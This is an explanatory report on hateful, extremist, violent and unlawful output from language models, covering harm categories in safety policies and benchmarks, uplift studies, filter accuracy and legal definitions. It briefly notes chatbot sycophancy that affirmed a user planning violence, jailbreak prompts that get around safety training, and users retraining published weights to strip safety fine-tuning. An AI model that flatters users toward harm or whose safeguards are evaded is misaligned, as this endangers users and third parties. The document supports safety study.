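# Hateful, Extremist, Violent and Unlawful Content from Language Models: Categories, Effects on Readers, and Filters

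## What harmful content is and who can be harmed by it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to text from a person. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for homework, office work, advice and company. The models can also write an insult aimed at a religious minority, an argument for joining a violent movement, a threat, or instructions for a crime. Researchers, regulators and companies call such output "harmful content", a loose term that covers both text that hurts the person reading it and text that causes harm only when someone acts on it.

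### How a model comes to write and to refuse

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they collect an immense number of text examples from across the internet and repeatedly adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts more accurately what text comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the result a base model. Developers often filter the data before training to reduce harmful material, but the base model still learns to continue any hateful writing that remains.

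Post-training makes the base model more like an assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, such as requests paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training rewards the kinds they prefer and penalises the rest. Part of this work is safety fine-tuning, which is meant to make the model safer. One result is refusals, which are replies that decline all or part of a request.

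A chatbot usually contains more than the model. Developers may add a filter, which is separate software that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. Refusals come from the model itself and depend on its weights. If the developer publishes those weights, users can retrain the model to undo its safety fine-tuning and run it without a filter.

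### Harmful and illegal

Safety researchers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give the example of bleach, which is a hazard. A chemical burn is a harm, and the risk is the likelihood of the burn together with its seriousness. Similarly, a model's tendency to produce slurs is a hazard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, present a standard test of how chatbots answer requests for dangerous or undesirable material, and they state that their categories apply to hazardous text and do not assess the risk of actual harm. Finding out whether the bad answers counted by such a test harmed anyone requires evidence about people.

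*Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a Council of Europe recommendation to its member states, distinguishes three kinds of expression: hate speech that criminal law prohibits, hate speech that is not a crime but is still subject to civil or administrative law, and offensive or harmful expression that states may not legitimately restrict. For the third kind, which it treats as lawful even when harmful, it proposes education and counter-speech, meaning speech that responds to the expression and challenges it.

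Whether content is unlawful also depends on the country. Glaun (2021), in *Germany’s Laws on Hate Speech, Nazi Propaganda & Holocaust Denial*, contrasts Germany, where publicly denying the Holocaust can bring up to five years in prison, with the United States, where the First Amendment limits what government may do about speech. A user who posts a chatbot-written denial online could therefore be prosecuted in Berlin but not in Boston. A model can also produce unlawful text that many readers would find innocuous, such as blasphemy, which Derczynski and colleagues point out remains an offence in many jurisdictions.

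Companies and test designers mostly use harm categories instead. These are named classes of content in a safety policy, with rules for what each includes and excludes, and they need not follow any country's law. Ghosh and colleagues apply the same rules to every locale, which makes results comparable, but a "violating" answer may be legal where the user lives.

### Text that hurts its reader and text that helps someone act

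Some text can do harm just by being read. Derczynski and colleagues give negative stereotypes about real people and graphic descriptions of violence as examples. Other text does harm only when someone uses it, for example by following a recipe to build and set off an incendiary device, or by posting a hundred fake comments as genuine.

When text can cause harm only if someone acts on it, the useful concept is uplift, meaning practical help toward a harmful act beyond what a person could easily find without the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework in which one AI company counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The company does not specify how much help is enough, which is a gap because almost any clear explanation saves a reader some time.

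Ghosh and colleagues draw a similar line when they grade chatbot answers. General information that any search engine would return is acceptable unless the user has shown malicious intent. An answer crosses the line if it enables a crime by providing uncommon knowledge, which can be either obscure or non-public facts or a plan assembled from available ones. An answer can therefore be unacceptable even if all its facts are online, because the user may not have been able to assemble them into a plan.

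If each new model is compared with what is already available, every release may look acceptable because it adds only a little risk, while the total keeps growing. Bengio and colleagues discuss the related idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that from existing models and other technologies.

### Three routes to harm

According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), those harmed by a model's output can include the reader, the people the text describes, the person in whose name it appears to be written, and society at large. Hateful, extremist, violent and unlawful content mostly reaches people by three routes.

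Harmful content can affect the user who reads it. For example, a Jewish student who asks a chatbot about the history of banking and gets back a conspiracy theory about Jews may feel fear or humiliation. Another reader of the same answer may come to believe it. Exposure means reading, hearing or seeing such content, whether or not the person went looking for it or belongs to the group under attack.

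Content can also harm the group it describes, including people who never read it. If a chatbot tells many users that Roma people are thieves, Roma people who have never opened the chatbot can suffer from what those users now think of them. Rauh and colleagues make this point about stereotypes generally, and Derczynski and colleagues add that the people concerned may not know the text exists, so they have no chance to object. Rauh and colleagues also observe that there is nothing wrong with a model referring to one doctor as "he", but a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender may do harm in aggregate.

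The third route to harm is through what the user does with the output. For example, a man might ask a chatbot for a series of threatening messages and send them to a former colleague who never used it. Uplift also falls under this route. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) cites two attacks, a mass stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, as examples of people contemplating violence who experimented with AI systems for planning or choosing targets. These cases show that attackers use chatbots, but they do not establish uplift, because the attackers might have found the same help elsewhere.

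A single text can cause more than one kind of harm. In their entry for hate speech, Derczynski and colleagues list psychological harm to the reader, social harm to the targeted group and legal harm to whoever publishes it. They treat the first two as intrinsic to the text, while the legal harm arises only if someone publishes it without a disavowal. Rauh and colleagues are more cautious about harm to readers, noting that an output may hurt some readers and not others, and that the person designing a test usually does not know who the reader will be. Perhaps for that reason, only 4 of the 17 tests they mapped in 2022 concerned a text's readers, while 14 concerned the people it describes.

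### A private conversation and a public feed

Most research on harmful online material developed from the study of posts. Everyone who sees a post on a public feed sees the same wording. Readers can dispute the post in replies or report it, and researchers can count it later.

A chatbot's answer has only one reader at first. The chatbot generates it in response to what that reader has just written, and the exchange can continue for weeks with nobody else present. Dukić and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, call such exchanges closed-loop conversations. These conversations lack social moderation, the informal correction that comes from other people's disagreement. Users also tend to attribute understanding and intention to a machine that writes fluently, which is known as the ELIZA effect, and many chatbots show sycophancy,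 a tendency to agree with the user.

Dukić and colleagues treat the man behind the 2021 Windsor attack as a typical case. He had a long relationship with an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika and came to see assassinating Queen Elizabeth II as a moral act. By their account, the chatbot never explicitly advocated terrorism, but it affirmed him. One case cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot.

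A hateful post may reach members of the targeted group directly, whereas a hateful answer from a language model reaches them only if the user is one of them or passes it on. The Council of Europe counts the nature and size of the audience among the factors that affect how severe hate speech is. In its list of expressions that states should consider criminal, incitement, insults and genocide denial must be public, but threats need not be. Such rules are hard to apply to an answer with a single reader. Answers are also harder to test, because the problem may be how a conversation shifts over forty exchanges rather than any one of them, and the test by Ghosh and colleagues covers only single exchanges.

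A conversation with a language model is not necessarily worse than a feed. A program that adapts to a person's grievance could also answer that person's specific doubts, and Dukić and colleagues see some promise in supervised uses of this kind. They also acknowledge that there is limited data linking exposure and interaction on extremist topics to real-world action.

### Measuring a filter's mistakes

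A content classifier is a program that assigns a text a harm category, a score, or both. If the score is above a set level, called the threshold, the system acts on the text, for example by blocking it or passing it to a human reviewer.

Three measures describe a classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that a classifier flags 80 of those along with 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, is 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is about 29% (80 of 278). When harmful messages are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false positive rate is low. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful messages but usually flags more harmless ones too.

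All three figures depend on somebody's prior judgement of which texts are harmful. Derczynski and colleagues note that automated detectors rarely if ever score perfectly, and that their developers often do not make clear how they defined terms such as "toxicity".

### Reading the studies of people

The two main kinds of exposure study are correlational studies and experiments. In a correlational study, researchers measure things without changing them, such as how much hate speech people report seeing and how anxious they are. A link between the two may mean that hate speech causes anxiety, that anxious people notice more hate speech, or that something else, such as living in a hostile neighbourhood, causes both. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign what each person sees, so the groups should differ only by chance in everything else. If the groups then differ by more than chance would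 explain, this suggests that what they saw caused the difference.

Researchers report the strength of a link as an effect size, which lets them compare studies that used different questionnaires. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If d is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group. Hedges' g is d reduced slightly, because d tends to be too large in small samples. The correlation r measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. By a rough convention, psychologists call a d or g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large; for r the figures are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

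Each of these numbers is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around it, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A value of 0 for d, g or r, or 1 for a ratio between two groups, means no effect. If the interval includes that value, the result is compatible with no effect but does not prove there was none.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for uplift in laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, against five without, a success ratio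 of 0.79 with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. When the researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model, their best estimate was a ratio of about 1.4, again with an interval that included 1, which would mean no effect.

The trial also included a small correlational study of the participants who had chatbots, in which heavier use did not reliably predict success at growing cells. If it had, the reason might have been that diligent people both type more questions and do better laboratory work.

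Results were very different for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold rise in the odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). It is evidently easier to show that models help people answer questions about a dangerous procedure than to show that they help people carry it out, at least with the mid-2025 models that Hong and colleagues tested.

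## How safety policies sort harmful content into categories

Counting a chatbot's harmful answers, or training a program to catch them, requires written rules for each category of harm. These rules usually include exceptions, and some policies add a severity scale.

### Rules, exceptions and severity

In *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020) wrote an unusually full set of rules for moderating online communities rather than chatbots. They combined the published policies of six platforms, including Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, with a United Nations human rights treaty and recommendations from civil society and health organisations. Their rules divide harmful content into 13 classes in four groups: hate and harassment, self-inflicted harm, ideological harm, and exploitation.

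One safety policy puts severe hate speech in a class called Identity Attack. The rule for this class lists things a moderator can look for, such as slurs, calls to exclude or harm a protected group, and comparisons of its members to insects or disease. It exempts slurs that people use about their own group, teaching about hate speech, and accounts of what somebody outside the conversation said. The class includes attacks on a religion's followers but not on the religion itself. Milder stereotypes, such as those about a group's spending habits, go into a separate class.

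Banko and colleagues kept words such as "hateful" and "toxic" out of their definitions because people interpret them differently. They cite an experiment by Ross and colleagues, who showed some raters Twitter's definition of hate speech and gave others no definition. Even the raters who saw the definition agreed poorly. They scored at most 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 0.67 is usually considered the lowest acceptable value. Waseem and Hovy, who wrote an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks, reached 0.84 on a similar measure. The two projects used different material and statistics, so the more detailed definition may not explain the whole difference.

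Exceptions matter because a history lesson, a novel and a recruitment leaflet can all contain the same sentence. The AILuminate chatbot test allows a chatbot to write a scene in which one bank robber urges another to go through with a heist, but not to urge a user to rob a bank. The chatbot may also describe hateful views for educational purposes if it portrays the victims respectfully. Ghosh and colleagues tell raters to presume a harmless purpose when a text is truly ambiguous. Text that condemns a crime needs no exception because the rules on crime cover only text that supports or assists it.

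A severity scale ranks texts that break a rule by how serious the violation is. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests using such rankings to decide which harms to deal with first. Banko and colleagues call a violation severe if, for example, it states a direct intention, threatens immediate or lasting harm, or breaks the law. On their scale, a threat to slap someone is mild and a credible threat to kill is severe.

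### Thirteen hazards, then twelve

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, drew up a list of 13 hazard categories for chatbots. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out the list in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* and wrote test prompts for seven of the categories. They spent ten weeks on the list, reviewed more than 25 earlier lists and interviewed 12 experts from civil society.

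Vidgen and colleagues wanted categories that did not overlap, so they wrote tie-breaking rules. Rape counts as a sex-related crime even though it is violent. Helping someone make nerve gas falls under indiscriminate weapons, while encouraging its use falls under violent crimes. Because each test prompt had to fit exactly one category, the prompts about indiscriminate weapons left out terrorists, although Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the subject concerns terrorism. Banko and colleagues had let a text belong to several classes. In their scheme, a call to shoot up a school is a threat of violence, and a call to shoot someone described by a racial slur is both a threat and an identity attack.

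AILuminate version 1.0 made elections part of specialised advice, which reduced the list to 12. Ghosh and colleagues arrange the categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, and intellectual property.
- Contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law. A company can switch these off where they do not apply, for instance in an app that offers erotic fiction to adults.

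They also made overlaps less important. A rater decides only whether an answer breaks the rules of any category, and need not say which.

Version 1.1 of AILuminate added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). In mid-2026 MLCommons was still using the same 12 categories, including in a newer test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Outside MLCommons, the Korean categories in *KSAFE-MM* (2026) draw on the 2024 version of the list, and *SalamahBench* (2026) uses the MLCommons hazard categories to combine several collections of Arabic test prompts.

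### Microsoft's four categories and the 314 of AIR 2024

Microsoft uses a much shorter list in Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service for developers, with only four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. The service rates the severity of a text in each category from 0 to 7, or on a simplified scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6 if the developer prefers. In the violence category, for example, a remark that some people need to be slapped is level 3, advice on killing a stranger without getting caught is level 5, and praise for extreme violence is level 7.

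The hate scale is less orderly. Microsoft defines level 2 to include positive statements that protect an identity group, but its example is "I hate you." Read literally, the definition ranks a defence of a minority higher than a neutral mention of it, and a developer who blocked everything from level 2 upwards would block some of these defences.

Microsoft's four categories (hate, sex, violence and self-harm) do not include crime as such. A phishing email or a guide to money laundering may fit none of them, so a developer who wants to block such text needs another filter.

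*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 risks drawn from 8 government policies, from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from 9 AI companies. It groups these risks into 45 categories, then into 16 broader ones, and finally into 4. The total is high partly because, for privacy and discrimination, the researchers paired every prohibited activity with every type of sensitive data or protected characteristic. These pairs account for 132 of the 314 risks.

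The catalogue in *AIR 2024* is more useful for comparing companies. Every company's policy mentioned harassment and criminal activity. Together the policies named 11 kinds of harassment, including trolling, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company named more than six. Mistral prohibited denial of events such as the Holocaust, while DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited text that beautifies wars of aggression. *AIR 2024* puts both rules under "celebrating suffering". These details come from policies dated 2024 or earlier, and companies revise their policies often.

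### Helping with a crime

AILuminate has two general categories for unlawful activity. Violent crimes include murder, assault, kidnapping, terrorism and cruelty to animals. Nonviolent crimes include fraud, theft, drug offences, hacking, making illegal firearms and threatening people. The "nonviolent" label is loose, because the category also contains arson and labour trafficking. Ghosh and colleagues place the whole category among hazards that are unlikely to cause physical harm. Banko and colleagues treat a threat to hurt someone as violent content, which seems closer to how the person threatened would see it.

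The same test applies to both categories. An answer may describe a crime or give facts about it, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" committing one. Vidgen and colleagues illustrate these three verbs with online scams. Giving instructions for a scam would enable it, telling a user who is considering one to go ahead would encourage it, and agreeing that scams are a good idea would endorse them.

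If a user announces a plan to run a scam and the chatbot replies that this is very interesting and asks to hear more, they also count the reply as unsafe because it doesn't challenge the user. The reply neither helps the user nor states approval, so it fails the test only if polite interest counts as encouragement.

The hardest distinction to make is between describing a crime and enabling it. An account of how pickpockets distract tourists helps tourists but could also help pickpockets. Ghosh and colleagues handle this by distinguishing common from uncommon knowledge, so they would allow a general account but not a detailed plan for robbing people at a particular station.

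Whether a request is dangerous sometimes depends entirely on who is asking. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of a person asking how to convince others that they are right, who could be a salesperson or could be planning to manipulate a victim. They left such prompts out of their test because the wording alone doesn't show the person's purpose. A category list therefore works best on requests whose purpose is clear, and good results on a test built from such requests are little evidence of how a model handles ambiguous ones.

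### Whose law applies

A category for crime also needs a way to decide what counts as a crime. Vidgen and colleagues chose activities that are illegal almost everywhere, drawing partly on a set of model criminal laws written for countries recovering from war. They excluded offences that usually lead only to a small fine, such as speeding and littering, and civil disputes, such as broken contracts. Even so, the 2024 list included prostitution, which is legal in some countries. AILuminate 1.0 no longer includes it among its examples of sex-related crimes.

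An international standard of this kind can miss acts that are illegal only in some places. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on the laws and customs of six places: Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Its prompts combine a short text with a picture. In one, a traveller wants to pack an e-cigarette. In most countries the chatbot can agree, but in Singapore, Taiwan and India that advice could lead the traveller to break the law. Raters who know the place judge whether the answer is safe there and, separately, whether it is culturally appropriate. For example, recommending a clock as a gift in Taiwan is safe but inappropriate, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

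Raters with local knowledge did not always agree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.91 or higher in Singapore and Bangladesh but between about 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. MLCommons is nevertheless working to adapt the 12 categories to each region as well as translate them, as *Expanding AILuminate* describes.

The main argument against following local law is that some laws suppress legitimate speech. The company policies in *AIR 2024* included bans on "subverting state power" and "undermining national unity", and the paper describes Chinese regulators' efforts to enforce some of these bans as censorship. A chatbot that treated every national law as a safety rule would refuse to help with political criticism wherever a government had outlawed it.

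In the e-cigarette case, the chatbot can help the traveller by mentioning the law. It makes sense to adapt warnings to local law but keep a core set of refusals the same in every country. Laws such as Germany's prohibition on Holocaust denial are harder to handle, because a company has to decide whether the chatbot should write the text at all.

### Where extremism sits

Lists of harmful content differ most in how they classify extremism. Banko and colleagues group it with terrorism and organised crime in one class under ideological harm. The class covers recruiting for such groups, praising them or their acts, assisting them and displaying their symbols, all of which count as severe. White supremacist extremism has its own subtype because it often looks different from a direct attack on a person. Its writers may write mainly about their own race, use coded phrases or express nostalgia for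 segregation.

Safety policies differ in where they place extremist content. AILuminate has no category for extremism. Vidgen and colleagues made terrorist groups, people and actions a subdivision of violent crimes, and Ghosh and colleagues still list terrorism as an example in that category. Extremist text that demeans a protected group can also fall under hate. Microsoft puts extremist groups and support for terrorism in the top two levels of violence, but its hate category for combined images and text also covers recruitment to extremist causes. *AIR 2024* puts violence and extremism under a separate heading from criminal activities.

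*Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a collection of 26 lists compiled by the American research institute Ai2, shows the same variety. One list, from the developers of the Llama 2 model, groups terrorism with theft as a crime. Another has a separate terrorism category that includes white supremacy.

The choice of categories affects what a policy can catch. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *A taxonomy for the classification of post organisational terrorist content* (2022) divides violent extremist material into inspirational content, which reinforces a violent mindset, ideological content, which promotes a violent extremist view of the world, and instructional content. AILuminate's rule on violent crimes clearly covers instructions for an attack and praise for one, but it fits ideological content less well. For example, a chatbot might write an essay arguing that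 elections should end and one religious community should govern everyone else. If the essay recommends no violence and insults nobody, it may break neither the rule on violent crimes nor the rule on hate.

Leaving that essay out may be deliberate, since a broad extremism category could also cover radical but peaceful politics. Banko and colleagues accept this risk by defining extremism to include peaceful expression. Unlike their rules on hate and threats, their rule on extremism lists no exceptions, so taken literally it would prohibit a museum caption that reproduces a terrorist group's flag.

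### Three texts under three lists

Three invented texts show how much these differences matter. The first is a line from a news report: "The court heard that Mr Hale had called his neighbour a [slur]." The second is praise: "The man who attacked the town hall is a hero." The third is a question: "How did the man who attacked the town hall get past the guards?" The table applies each list's written rules to these texts, though a working filter might not follow those rules.

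| Text | Banko and colleagues | AILuminate (Ghosh and colleagues) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur quoted in a news report | Allowed | Allowed | Hate, probably level 1 |
| Praise for an attacker | Violation, severe or mild | Violation | Violence, level 4 or 7 |
| Question about a past attack | Allowed | Depends on the chatbot's answer | Violence, probably level 2 |

The two lists with explicit exceptions both exempt the news report. Banko and colleagues exclude accounts of other people's speech, and AILuminate allows hateful language in documentary contexts. Microsoft's scale requires more interpretation. A racial slur reaches level 4 when the writer intends to hurt people because of their identity. The reporter doesn't intend this, so the closest fit is level 1, which covers terms whose meaning depends on context. A classifier could still assign level 4 if it recognised the slur but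 not that it was quoted.

All three lists count the praise as harmful, but they differ on how severe it is. In Banko and colleagues' scheme, the severity depends on the attacker's motive. If he acted for an extremist group, praising him is automatically severe. If he had a private grudge against the council, the sentence is glorification of violence, and it would probably be mild because it threatens nobody. Microsoft's level 4 includes undeserved praise for abusers and level 7 includes praise for extreme violence, so the level depends on how violent the attack was. AILuminate has no severity levels, and the sentence fails unless a character in a story says it.

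The policies differ most on the question. Banko and colleagues exempt historical descriptions of violence, and the question doesn't glorify the attack. Ghosh and colleagues grade only the chatbot's answer, using the question as context. They would pass a summary of press reports about the guards but fail a plan for getting past similar guards. Microsoft's level 2 covers real-world violence described without gore or approval, which fits the question. A factual answer could score much higher, because level 6 includes "content describing extremist groups and terroristic organizations". Microsoft's example for that level is a call to kill people in God's name, so the company probably has propaganda in mind, but the wording would also cover an encyclopedia entry on the group behind the attack.

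A count of harmful texts therefore depends on the list of categories used. Two companies that checked these three texts against different lists could report different totals without either having made a mistake.

### Few broad categories or many narrow ones

Banko and colleagues favour narrow classes. Their best argument is that different violations require different responses. In most countries a platform must report child sexual abuse material to the police, whereas an insult containing sexual words usually has no legal consequences. A single category for sexual content would include both, so someone would have to separate them before acting. Narrow classes also let a company tell a user what was wrong with a post.

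Classifiers are easier to train on broad categories because each category has more examples to learn from. For this reason, *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven. One merged category covers both publishing a person's private details and leaking company secrets. The paper calls the conversion back to the original hazards lossy, meaning that a label for a merged category doesn't show which original hazard applied.

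Researchers who combine tests that used different category lists have to re-sort the content into one list. *SalamahBench* places both social stereotypes and hateful language under hate, although Banko and colleagues keep stereotypes apart from severe attacks. It also puts misinformation that causes material harm under specialised advice, and profanity and other content that doesn't fit elsewhere under "Others". The combined data are easier to compare, but a high failure rate for "hate" could reflect slurs, stereotypes or both.

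A long list of categories can still be imprecise. The 314 entries in *AIR 2024* are mostly names of risks, and a rater could not apply a name such as "trolling" without a definition and some exceptions. Waseem and Hovy obtained good agreement among raters with a detailed definition of a few kinds of attack. Long lists can also create doubt about what they omit. If a policy names six kinds of harassment, a moderator may wonder whether a seventh is allowed.

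Using two levels of categories avoids part of the problem. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a collection of safety data for models that handle both images and text, has 55 narrow categories inside 15 broad ones. The researchers used the narrow categories to find varied examples and the broad ones to label them. Companies would benefit from labeling the narrow category too when it changes what they must do next. Recruitment for a terrorist group and praise for a lone attacker would then have different narrow labels, even if a public report counted both as violent content.

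## Where hate speech, extremism and incitement begin

Hate speech, extremism and incitement overlap, but people use different criteria to define where each begins. For hate speech they ask whom a text attacks and why, for extremism what goal it promotes, and for incitement what it is likely to make somebody do.

### Attack, insult and opinion

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 55 studies, defines hate speech broadly as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of religion, race, ethnicity, nationality, colour, descent or gender. It adds that such rhetoric expresses disdain for a group rather than for an individual as such. This distinguishes hate speech from ordinary insult. For example, a chatbot that calls a Sikh user's business plan idiotic insults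 that user, but if it adds that Sikhs are too stupid to run a business, it demeans all Sikhs.

The list of characteristics also affects what the definition covers. This list omits disability and sexual orientation, so the definition would not cover a text describing disabled people as a burden on everyone else, however cruel the text was.

A text can also offend a whole community without being hate speech. The *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), which came out of expert workshops run by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), separates a religion from its followers, as Banko and colleagues' rules do. By that distinction, restrictions on speech should protect people but leave beliefs and institutions open to criticism. "Catholic teaching on contraception is cruel" is therefore an opinion about a doctrine, while "Catholics are cruel" attacks the people who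 hold it.

Speech in political disputes about a group's rights is harder to classify. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has largely allowed provocative comments about transgender people's access to bathrooms and sport, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. Paolo Carozza, a member of the Board, said the Board would draw the line at speech that was a direct and likely cause of physical attacks. Madriaza and colleagues' definition doesn't require physical harm. The two standards differ partly because Madriaza and colleagues were choosing studies to review, while the Board decides whether posts stay online.

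Discussing hatred means reporting an attack without making it. A language model asked to summarise an antisemitic pamphlet can go from reporting to attacking by accident. It might attribute the claims to the pamphlet's author in the first paragraph but drop the attribution by the third, where the claims would then read as the model's own.

### Hate without a slur

Implicit hate speech conveys an attack without stating it. An invented example is "Another bank has failed. I wonder which synagogue the chairman goes to." The text contains no slur and makes no explicit claim about Jews, but a reader who knows the old conspiracy theory that Jews control the banks will infer one. Writers also imply hate through irony, code words that only insiders recognise, and true but selectively chosen crime reports.

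One way to judge such a text is to write out the implied claim and apply the usual definition to it. Here the implied claim is that Jews ruin banks, which is plainly an attack. But two people may write out different claims. "They always look after their own" could refer to an ethnic group or to the family next door, and only the earlier conversation shows which. A strict rule about implication will therefore catch some innocent remarks, along with a good deal of deliberate hatred that a rule requiring explicit abuse would miss.

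### Three definitions of extremism

Text can be extremist without attacking a protected group, or hateful without belonging to any movement, so researchers looking for extremism need to define it separately. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) compared three definitions of extremism on text used to train language models.

The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* defines extremism as promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance. The ideology must aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to overturn or replace the country's liberal parliamentary democracy, or to deliberately make it easier for others to do either. The government uses the definition to avoid giving extremist groups a platform, money or legitimacy. It is not a criminal test, and the government acknowledges that most extremist material is legal.

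J. M. Berger, an American writer on extremism, defines it as the belief that one's own group cannot succeed or survive without hostile action against another group. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks through discrimination to genocide.

Alex Schmid, a scholar of terrorism, describes extremism as political expression that the moderate mainstream of a democracy finds unacceptable. He says extremists tend to be intolerant, fanatical and opposed to democracy and pluralism. They also tend to prefer violence to persuasion and uniformity to diversity, and to think the end justifies the means.

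Suppose a chatbot writes a friendly column for a neighbourhood newsletter, proposing a law that would require families with foreign-born grandparents, including citizens, to move "back home". The chatbot describes this as good housekeeping, wishes the families well and writes that the town can never thrive until they leave. The column contains no slurs or calls for violence. Researchers call this kind of writing mainstreaming because it makes an extreme idea sound ordinary.

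Berger's definition fits the column most easily because the writer ties the town's success to removing an out-group. The definition applies even though the column's tone is pleasant.

The UK definition also seems to fit, since expelling citizens because of their descent would destroy their rights. But the accompanying guidance exempts lawful campaigning for a change in the law. Under the same guidance, officials should first identify the author's intention. If that is unclear, they should look for a pattern, typically three or more instances within six months, so one column by an unknown writer might not qualify.

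The column only partly fits Schmid's definition. It prefers uniformity to diversity, but it is neither fanatical nor violent, and it tries to persuade. The requirement that the mainstream find the idea unacceptable is a deeper problem. If columns like this one succeed, the mainstream will come to accept the idea, and the definition will fit it less well.

Nikolaev and Mattheis tested the definitions on a random sample of 200,000 documents. They asked language models whether each document met each definition, had a second model check the positive answers, and drew ten of the confirmed texts for each definition. Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, then read all thirty closely. The table shows what these texts were.

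| Result of close reading | UK government | Berger | Schmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Hate speech with no extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mainstreaming of extreme beliefs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| News report | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclear without local knowledge | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other, not extremist | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only Berger's definition returned a mainstreaming text, as the newsletter example suggests it would, but one text is weaker evidence than the larger counts. One of the models, Gemma 4, flagged 195 documents under the UK definition, and nearly four-fifths of them also met each of the other two definitions. It flagged 301 under Berger's, and about half of those did not meet the UK definition. The choice of definition therefore matters more for borderline material than for blatant extremism.

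The experiment also used a simplified version of the UK definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis gave the models the core wording and told them to ignore the source and author of each document, but the UK government treats its guidance on context and intention as an essential part of the definition. A filter built from the core wording alone applies a broader rule than the one the government published.

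Even the full version has critics. Humanists UK, which campaigns on behalf of non-religious people, objected that parts of it are broad, vague and potentially arbitrary. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) welcomed its attention to behaviour but warned that a narrow focus on ideology is poorly suited to a threat that increasingly comes from loose violent networks online. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, an official review of British terrorism law, Hall (2025) observes that proposals to ban groups for extremism tend to come to nothing because nobody can find a satisfactory legal definition.

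### What the law counts as incitement

Courts have had more success with incitement, although the threshold varies greatly. The American test comes from the US Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally where people in hoods, some of them armed, burned a cross. In a speech, he warned that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

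The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and struck down the Ohio law because it punished mere advocacy. The Court held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. This test protects an essay arguing that revolution is morally necessary, but not a man urging an angry crowd to burn down the house in front of them.

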